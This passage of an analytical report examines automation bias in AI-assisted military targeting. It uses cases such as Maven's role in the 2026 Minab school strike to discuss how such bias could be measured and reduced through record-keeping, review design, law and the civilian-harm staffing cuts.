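A missing record would explain both answers. If a file has no field for AI, investigators will find no indication of AI in it, even if analysts used it. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments and found that they have not so far examined the technology behind the choice of target. "No indication" is therefore weak evidence that AI was not used, unless the investigators examined the targeting software itself.

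AI probably played some part. The military announced that it had struck more than 85 targets that night, and Moore gave the same number for the strikes that algorithms had helped with, so Moore seems to have meant all or nearly all of them. But the Pentagon also described the operation as an attack on seven facilities, and nobody has explained how 85 strikes, 85 targets and seven facilities relate to each other.

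Even confirmation that the strike used computer vision would not show that automation bias contributed to al-Rawi's death. The software might have correctly identified the car, or a building or launcher nearby, while people missed a student standing in the dark, or saw him and misjudged the blast. To find out whether anyone deferred to the software, an investigator would need to know what it had detected, what the analyst had checked, and whether anyone had looked for bystanders.

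The US military has since begun to label some of its AI output. In 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Maven's computer vision, said the agency used AI so routinely that it had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. Central Command should be able to answer the same question next time if that label stays attached when a product becomes a nomination and then a strike order, but staff will lose the link again if they copy the coordinates into another system without the label.

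### Iran, 2026: the school in Minab

The war with Iran was the first in which the United States used the Maven Smart System on a very large scale. CSIS writes that Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, by the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day, about a third of the first day's total.

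These counts cover only targets struck, so they don't show how many nominations people rejected. A thousand strikes could come from 1,050 nominations or from 5,000. "Helped" also covers many tasks, from finding a target to choosing a weapon or passing on an order. Many first-day targets had probably been on a list for years, and the people who originally chose them may never have used Maven.

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in the town of Minab was among the sites hit on the first day, 28 February. A UN fact-finding mission found that two American cruise missiles struck it and killed 157 people, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are somewhat higher. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

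On 11 March, officials familiar with the Pentagon's preliminary investigation told The New York Times (2026) that the United States was at fault. Investigators had looked into whether AI models or other software were the cause, but the officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause and human error a more likely one. The Washington Post, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also reported that the target list probably contained an intelligence error. The building had once been part of a military base, and the military's data did not reflect its new use.

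A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) gave more detail from former officials and people familiar with the campaign. The site had probably long been on a list that American analysts had compiled over decades. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public business listings included the school. Under the usual procedure, people review each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images, but it is unclear whether anyone did so here.

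Albergotti's sources conclude that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. Software could have compared the images or searched the web for a school, but the Maven system in use at the time evidently did not prevent the strike. Computer vision can't alert anyone to a changed building if it is used only after a person has noticed the change.

Later reports made it harder to separate human error from the role of AI. Three sources told CNN that the military had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In October, EconoTimes summarised a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from people involved in the Pentagon's internal review. They said that military records still labelled the school as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps,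 a branch of Iran's armed forces, and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much.

This is the closest thing to a finding of automation bias in any of the five cases, but it is a second-hand account of what unnamed people said about an unpublished review. It doesn't establish that the staff who trusted Maven too much were the ones who handled the school, or what they would have done without Maven. It is consistent with the earlier statements about human error, because automation bias is a human error that people can make even when the software works as designed.

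At least three failures could have led to the strike, possibly in combination. First, the record was old, and it would have been just as wrong in a system without AI. Second, people may have skipped a check because the site appeared as a recommendation. That would be automation bias, since satellite images and business listings were available to them. Third, commanders or staff may have skipped the check for other reasons, such as the pace of the campaign or the ignored warnings. Bloomberg's sources also said that specialists in civilian harm had not assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role.

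An investigator could distinguish the second failure from the third by looking at the other sites with old records. If staff rechecked these sites less often when Maven recommended them than when they came from a planner's own list, automation bias would be the better explanation. If staff rechecked hardly any sites from either source, the problem would lie with time, staffing or command.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That argument holds whether the old data came through Maven or on paper, because the duty to check belongs to the people who carry out the attack.

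Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir later made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. This suggests that in February it did these things poorly or not at all. Maven still can't correct old entries in the military's main databases. Reviewers may also come to assume that somebody has checked any target without a flag, which would make an omission error more likely whenever the software misses a school.

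The Pentagon has said little in public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an official told the Associated Press the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, yet more than 120 days later there was no final accounting. Members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In late October, the Pentagon still had not announced a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that month that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, and hardly anyone disputes that a person approved the strike, but what that person checked first remains an open question.

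### What the records would have to contain

To measure how operators treat nominations in the field, a force would have to keep the same few facts about every nomination, including those that led to no strike:

| Record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| All nominations, with the score, position in the queue and threshold, and whether anyone reviewed them | The acceptance rate among cases that people really looked at |
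| The software and version behind each nomination, kept through to the strike | Whether AI played a part, which Central Command could not tell in Iraq |
| The date of the newest evidence for each target | Whether reviewers approved old records such as the one for Minab |
| The reviewer's own judgement before seeing the machine's | The switching rate |
| Which images and files the reviewer opened, and for how long | Whether there was a real check |
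| The reason for each rejection | Whether the reviewer doubted the target or held back for another reason |
| Later findings about approved targets and a sample of rejected ones | How many decisions were right |

Some of these records must already exist, since Maven stores analysts' verdicts on its detections and software of this kind can easily record when someone opens an image. The reviewer's first judgement is harder to get because people would have to change how they work, and reliable findings about rejected targets are even harder to get.

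"No way of knowing" may therefore mean that Central Command has no such data, that the data is in a system its investigators don't use, or that the spokesperson had no access to it, and outsiders can't tell which. A force could publish quarterly statistics without revealing any targets, such as the share of nominations that reviewers rejected, the median time they spent on each, and how often a second team disagreed with them.

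A useful measurement of automation bias would not take many years of war. If reviewers accepted 10 percent of wrong nominations from software and 5 percent of those from human analysts, a force would need about 435 nominations known to be wrong from each source to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If three in ten nominations are wrong, and a second team can establish whether a nomination was right in one case out of ten, reviewers would have to review 14,500 from each source. Manson gives Maven's capacity as 5,000 targets a day, so the software could supply its share in three days, but the human analysts would need far longer.

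## What makes people check a recommendation properly?

Measurements like these would show how often a force's reviewers approve wrong nominations, but not how to reduce those errors. Kahn and colleagues group the remedies into training, design and processes. There is no known published test of any of these remedies on soldiers working through a ranked queue, so most of the evidence comes from students, pilots and readers of medical scans.

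### Answering before the machine does

An analyst could study the image and record a verdict before the software shows its yellow box and score, then keep or change that verdict. That way, the box can't influence the first search, and the record shows whether the software changed the decision.

Kunar's results support this order, since people who searched an image before seeing the software's marks missed fewer cancers. But participants in the drone experiments also answered first, and they usually changed their answer when the robot gave a different one. The difference is probably that answering first offers little protection to people without good grounds for their answer. Kunar's participants could look for the cancer in the image itself, while the drone participants had only their memory of a photograph to set against the robot's answer.

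The main drawback is time. If searching an image without help takes three minutes and checking a box takes 20 seconds, a thousand images take 50 hours instead of less than six. A force could hide the box in a random tenth of cases, which would add about four and a half hours. That would keep the analysts in practice and still produce a switching rate, but they would make the other 900 decisions as before. For strikes on buildings, where a mistake can kill a family, hiding the box every time seems worth the extra hours.

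### Training and accountability

Telling people that a machine can fail does little to make them check it. Skitka's students had heard that their aid was fallible but still followed most of its wrong directives. Training that includes actual machine errors should work better, because people see what a failure looks like and practise catching it.

Training that exposes people to the machine's errors can also make them trust it too little. The Australian trainees saw labels that were wrong half the time, and many stopped trusting the software. To teach trainees to trust the software as much as its accuracy warrants, an instructor needs to include plenty of cases in which it is right, along with errors the real system makes, such as mistaking wrecks, decoys or farm trailers in snow for targets. If the real error rate is one in 100, a trainee who reviews 200 images will see only about two errors,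 so the instructor has to add more and tell trainees that the training set contains extra errors. Operators may also need new training after each major software update, because the new version may fail in different conditions.

Knowledge of the subject helps too. The volunteers who flew the imaginary spacecraft accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they had learned about dust storms and entry angles. West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians did, but their background in AI didn't explain the difference.

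Most of the military AI bills that US senators introduced in 2026 would require training on a system's limits. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), none of them describes what effective training would involve or how it should deal with automation bias. A bill by Senators Mark Kelly and Tom Cotton would at least require the Pentagon to study when AI improves or degrades human performance.

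The evidence on personal accountability is mixed. Airline pilots performed no better when researchers made them accountable, although pilots who felt accountable regardless of the experiment checked more. In a later experiment, published in 2000, Skitka's group found less automation bias among students who had to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Perhaps pilots already feel so responsible that an experimenter can add little, and if so, the same may be true of officers.

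How well reviewers check a recommendation also depends a lot on what they have to answer for. If a wrong approval can end their careers and a wrong rejection has no consequences for them, they have a reason to reject every doubtful target, including real missile launchers. If their commander complains only about delays, they have a reason to approve.

### When an explanation helps

An explanation improves scrutiny when it gives the reviewer something to check. If the software highlights the shape that it classified as a gun barrel, the analyst can look at that spot and see whether it is actually a trailer's drawbar. A sentence stating that the object "matches known artillery patterns" sounds equally convincing whether the object is a howitzer or a trailer.

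How much a convincing explanation should count depends on how often wrong nominations come with one:

odds after = odds before × P(convincing | right) / P(convincing | wrong)

Suppose 70 percent of nominations are correct, odds of 7 to 3. Reviewers who check the highlighted shapes find them convincing for 90 percent of the correct nominations and 30 percent of the wrong ones. A convincing explanation then triples the odds to 7 to 1, or about 88 percent. Now suppose the software writes fluent arguments that convince reviewers 90 percent of the time, whether the nomination is right or wrong. A convincing argument then leaves the probability at 70 percent. A reviewer who assumes that wrong nominations rarely come with good arguments may still feel 88 percent sure, with no basis for the extra confidence.

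The experiments offer some support for this distinction. Analysts in the trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin mostly sided with an AI agent that argued for whichever option a coin flip had picked. The spacecraft volunteers could read the charts themselves, and those who understood the charts' subject caught more of the computer's errors. The two tasks differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Israeli personnel treated AI and human recommendations more alike when they had more detail, but that doesn't show they became better at rejecting bad ones.

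Even an explanation that operators can check may leave out the fact they need. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) points out that a system can be opaque because the model is hard to interpret, because nobody can see what data went into it, or because the details are classified. The claim that Maven recommended the school in Minab rests only on what unnamed people told Bloomberg. If it is true, the date of the newest evidence would probably have helped operators more than a perfect account of Maven's reasons.

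### Showing doubts and alternatives

Software can also show reviewers how uncertain each output is. A bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would require uncertain or anomalous outputs to go to a person for additional review, according to Just Security. This would direct reviewers' attention to borderline cases, where it probably does the most good. But it works only if the confidence scores are reliable. The Air Force program whose stated confidence far exceeded its accuracy would have sent few of its errors for review. A good decoy that gets a high score would also avoid the additional review.

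Talbert's remedy for the triage trap, showing the options that the software rejected, is the only one discussed so far that could show the reviewer a missing target. But it takes up the reviewer's attention. Three alternatives for each of 200 nominations add 600 items to read, and obviously weak alternatives may only make the first choice look better. A cell could ask for alternatives only for the strikes where a mistake would do the most harm, or pull a random sample from below the threshold.

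### Planted errors, minimum times and shorter lists

Airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell the screener afterwards. A targeting cell could likewise plant false nominations among the real ones. If a model makes one error in 10,000 cases and the cell plants one in every 100, reviewers see about 101 errors per 10,000 instead of one, which gives them a reason to keep looking.

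Planted errors also make it possible to estimate how often a reviewer approves a wrong nomination. A person who handles 400 nominations in a shift would see four planted ones, or 100 in 25 shifts. If that person approves ten of the 100, their true rate of wrong approvals for errors of this kind is probably between 6 and 17 percent. A planted target could lead to a real strike if it were passed on, so the software would have to block it from every later step. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the fakes.

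A minimum review time would keep the "approve" button locked for, say, five minutes. Nobody seems to have tested this in targeting, but laboratory results suggest that giving people time to check doesn't ensure that they do. The spacecraft volunteers had no time limit and still accepted about 40 percent of the wrong recommendations in some conditions. A five-minute minimum would also limit a cell of twenty people to 240 targets an hour, compared with the 1,000 the US Army hopes for, and would be far too long for responding to an incoming missile.

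A cap on the length of the list uses the same arithmetic without locking any buttons. With R reviewers, T minutes each and t minutes needed per nomination, the longest list they can review properly is

N = R · T / t

Ten reviewers who each have 480 minutes and spend 12 minutes per nomination can review 400 nominations. Capping nominations at that number is close to what Human Rights Watch asks for when it calls for the speed and scale of military AI to stay within users' cognitive capacities. A cap relieves pressure on every reviewer, but it leaves real targets off the list, and commanders who want more strikes can undo it by declaring that a review takes only two minutes.

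Keeping logs for later audit takes reviewers almost no time. Logs can't prevent the mistakes they record, but an auditor with the time and authority to read them can find which analysts, models or types of target produce most of the errors.

### Which rules require a real check?

The law of war already requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and assess the harm they expect to cause. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, sets out these precautions. The United States hasn't ratified the treaty, but states widely accept the basic duty to take precautions as customary law, which applies even without ratification. The duty is the same whether the target came from software or a paper list.

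Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, examine how this duty applies at each stage of targeting, from identifying a target to attacking it. Drawing on the reported Israeli use of decision-support systems, they argue that the software now takes part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and so can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. They reject the assumption that such systems are benign because they only assist people. If they are right, final approval can't make up for checks that nobody made at earlier stages.

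How much checking is "feasible" depends on the circumstances, and armed forces can cite the pressure of combat to justify checking less. Human Rights Watch argues that a force shouldn't be able to choose a fast method and then use the resulting time pressure as an excuse. This seems persuasive for a planned opening strike, where the attacker picks the day, but it is harder to apply when the enemy also sets the pace.

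The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. That probably includes the software that ranks threats in a Patriot battery, but not separate planning software such as Maven. The directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a person to approve every attack. ARI (2026), a US group that campaigns for AI regulation, complains that the phrase is undefined and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive at any time without a vote in Congress.

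According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary what would offset the risks if the revision curtailed operators' ability to exercise judgement. CSIS wants the directive to cover software that selects and engages targets without further human intervention, but even that wider definition would exclude a system whose users approve each strike.

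Congress may go further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version of the annual defence bill would extend the directive to AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, including target development and weapon choice. This would cover Maven. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved its own rules.

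A separate House bill would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This is sensible where an analyst would otherwise look only at the image the model has already scanned. But a record that human analysts compiled years ago is also a non-AI source, so the old entry for the Minab school might satisfy the rule unless the rule also requires recent evidence.

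Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that two international texts mention automation bias by name. One is the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a US initiative in which states say they should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to reduce the risk of automation bias. The other is the November 2025 version of the "rolling text", a working draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons.

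| Rule | Binding? | Does it cover decision-support systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions in attack | Yes, under the law of war | Yes, like any other means of choosing targets |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Within the Pentagon, as policy | Probably only as part of a weapon system |
| Political Declaration (2023) | No | Yes |
| UN rolling text | No, a draft | Generally not, if a person approves each strike |
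| US bills of 2026 | Only if enacted | Some would |

Only one of these is both binding on states and broad enough to cover a ranked queue, and it doesn't specify how to review one. Just Security finds that the Senate bills also leave open how much time, information and independence an operator needs for human involvement to work as a safeguard.

### Is the final approval the wrong safeguard?

Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reported. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, and none from the Pentagon.

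Michael Santoro, a professor of management, expresses a similar doubt about human approval in an essay for the Modern War Institute, but he wants to move control elsewhere. He imagines soldiers with a report linking a white van to an unspecified threat. When a white van appears, they must judge it by its movements, its timing and how unusual it looks. If those cues are regular enough to guide a person, Santoro argues, engineers can in principle build them into a model. If they aren't, he says, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress, which is a poor basis for killing anyone. He answers people who say that every battle is new by arguing that a situation too strange for a well-trained model will probably be too strange for a tired operator as well.

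He also argues that commanders, lawyers and politicians should decide before an engagement, rather than during it, how many missed threats are worth one dead civilian, and set the system's limits accordingly. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of second-guessing individual targets. Responsibility would extend to the people who designed, bought and deployed the system, with different consequences for honest mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing.

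Kahn describes how F/A-18 pilots keep both hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Under the flight manual, the pilot must remain "out of the loop" but monitor the launch closely.

Santoro's most convincing argument is about thresholds. If the reports on Lavender are accurate, an officer with 20 seconds per name could do very little about a list that a commander had lengthened by accepting weaker matches. Some lawmakers also want limits at the design stage. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require AI systems used for force to have error rates no higher than those of trained human operators, according to Just Security. That is a useful minimum standard, but a system that matches the human error rate and finds ten times as many targets will make ten times as many mistakes.

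His case against late review depends on the operator having little time and no more information than the system. That may be true of a gunner facing a van, but in the case of the school in Minab, a standing target list gave planners time to check, and satellite images and business listings could have revealed the mistake. A carrier launch is also much more predictable than a town, and the aircraft's computer has nearly all the information it needs. Even if engineers could one day teach a model to recognise a school, that doesn't help when the fielded model can't.

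A late reviewer doesn't need to be reliable to be worth having, either. Let p again be the share of correct nominations, h the share of correct ones that the reviewer accepts, and f the share of wrong ones. Let C be the harm of a wrong strike and M the harm of a missed target. Review does more good than harm if

(1 − p)(1 − f)·C > p(1 − h)·M

Suppose 950 of 1,000 nominations are correct, and a wrong strike does ten units of harm while a missed target does one. A reviewer who rejects only 10 of the 50 wrong nominations, along with 47 correct ones, prevents 100 units of harm and causes 47. This reviewer is bad, but removing the review would make things worse. Rejecting nominations at random, however, would do more harm than good.

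Human Rights Watch gives a legal reason to keep a person involved. Deciding whether expected civilian harm would be excessive takes judgement about the particular situation, which statistical inference can't replace. A threshold set in March can't account for a bridge's value to the enemy in June, or for refugees who have since camped beside it. But this establishes only that somebody must judge, and Human Rights Watch itself warns that automation bias and haste erode that judgement. It calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards exist, but a moratorium would also deprive analysts of detections that help them find real targets.

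Design limits and late review can work together, and Santoro's own proposal seems to need both. Operators can't tell that a system has started to mislabel trailers unless somebody checks several trailers individually. The most useful reviewer probably has evidence the software lacks, enough time to use it, and no quota of targets to meet.

### Fewer people whose job is to object

The Pentagon's Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response program, set up in 2022, placed staff in the regional commands to study how civilians lived in a combat zone. Some of them acted as a "red team" that argued against proposed strikes, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), an article based on ProPublica's reporting.

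In early 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked the top commanders to choose between cutting 65 percent of the program's staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and closing the program. Nine chose the 65 percent cut, the smallest offered, and two refused all three options. Central Command asked to keep all 16 of its staff and warned that losing them would mean an "increased risk of target misidentification". Hegseth made much deeper cuts. By the start of the war with Iran, the program had shrunk from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time.

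Central Command had said it needed at least nine people, but it was left with one. The Intercept (2026), citing Admiral Cooper, also reports that one person remained, but says the original team had ten people, not 16. The program's research and training centre shrank from nearly 40 people to seven, according to Just Security. According to a letter from the lawmakers Crow and Warren, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026), dated 13 May, found that dedicated staff had left their posts across the department.

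If 16 people had split the 1,000 targets of the war's first day over a 12-hour shift, they could have spent about eleven and a half minutes on each, while one person working alone would have had 43 seconds. Such staff do most of their work before a war starts and wouldn't examine every target, so the real effect of the cuts is harder to calculate. No published figures show how many strikes the program stopped or how often its objections were right. The commanders' support is still fairly good evidence of the program's value, because they told a secretary who wanted "maximum lethality" that the staff made their forces more precise and more lethal.

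In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed rebuilding the program with 70 full-time staff. Defense One reported in August that the same commanders had endorsed the plan, which was still a proposal at the time.
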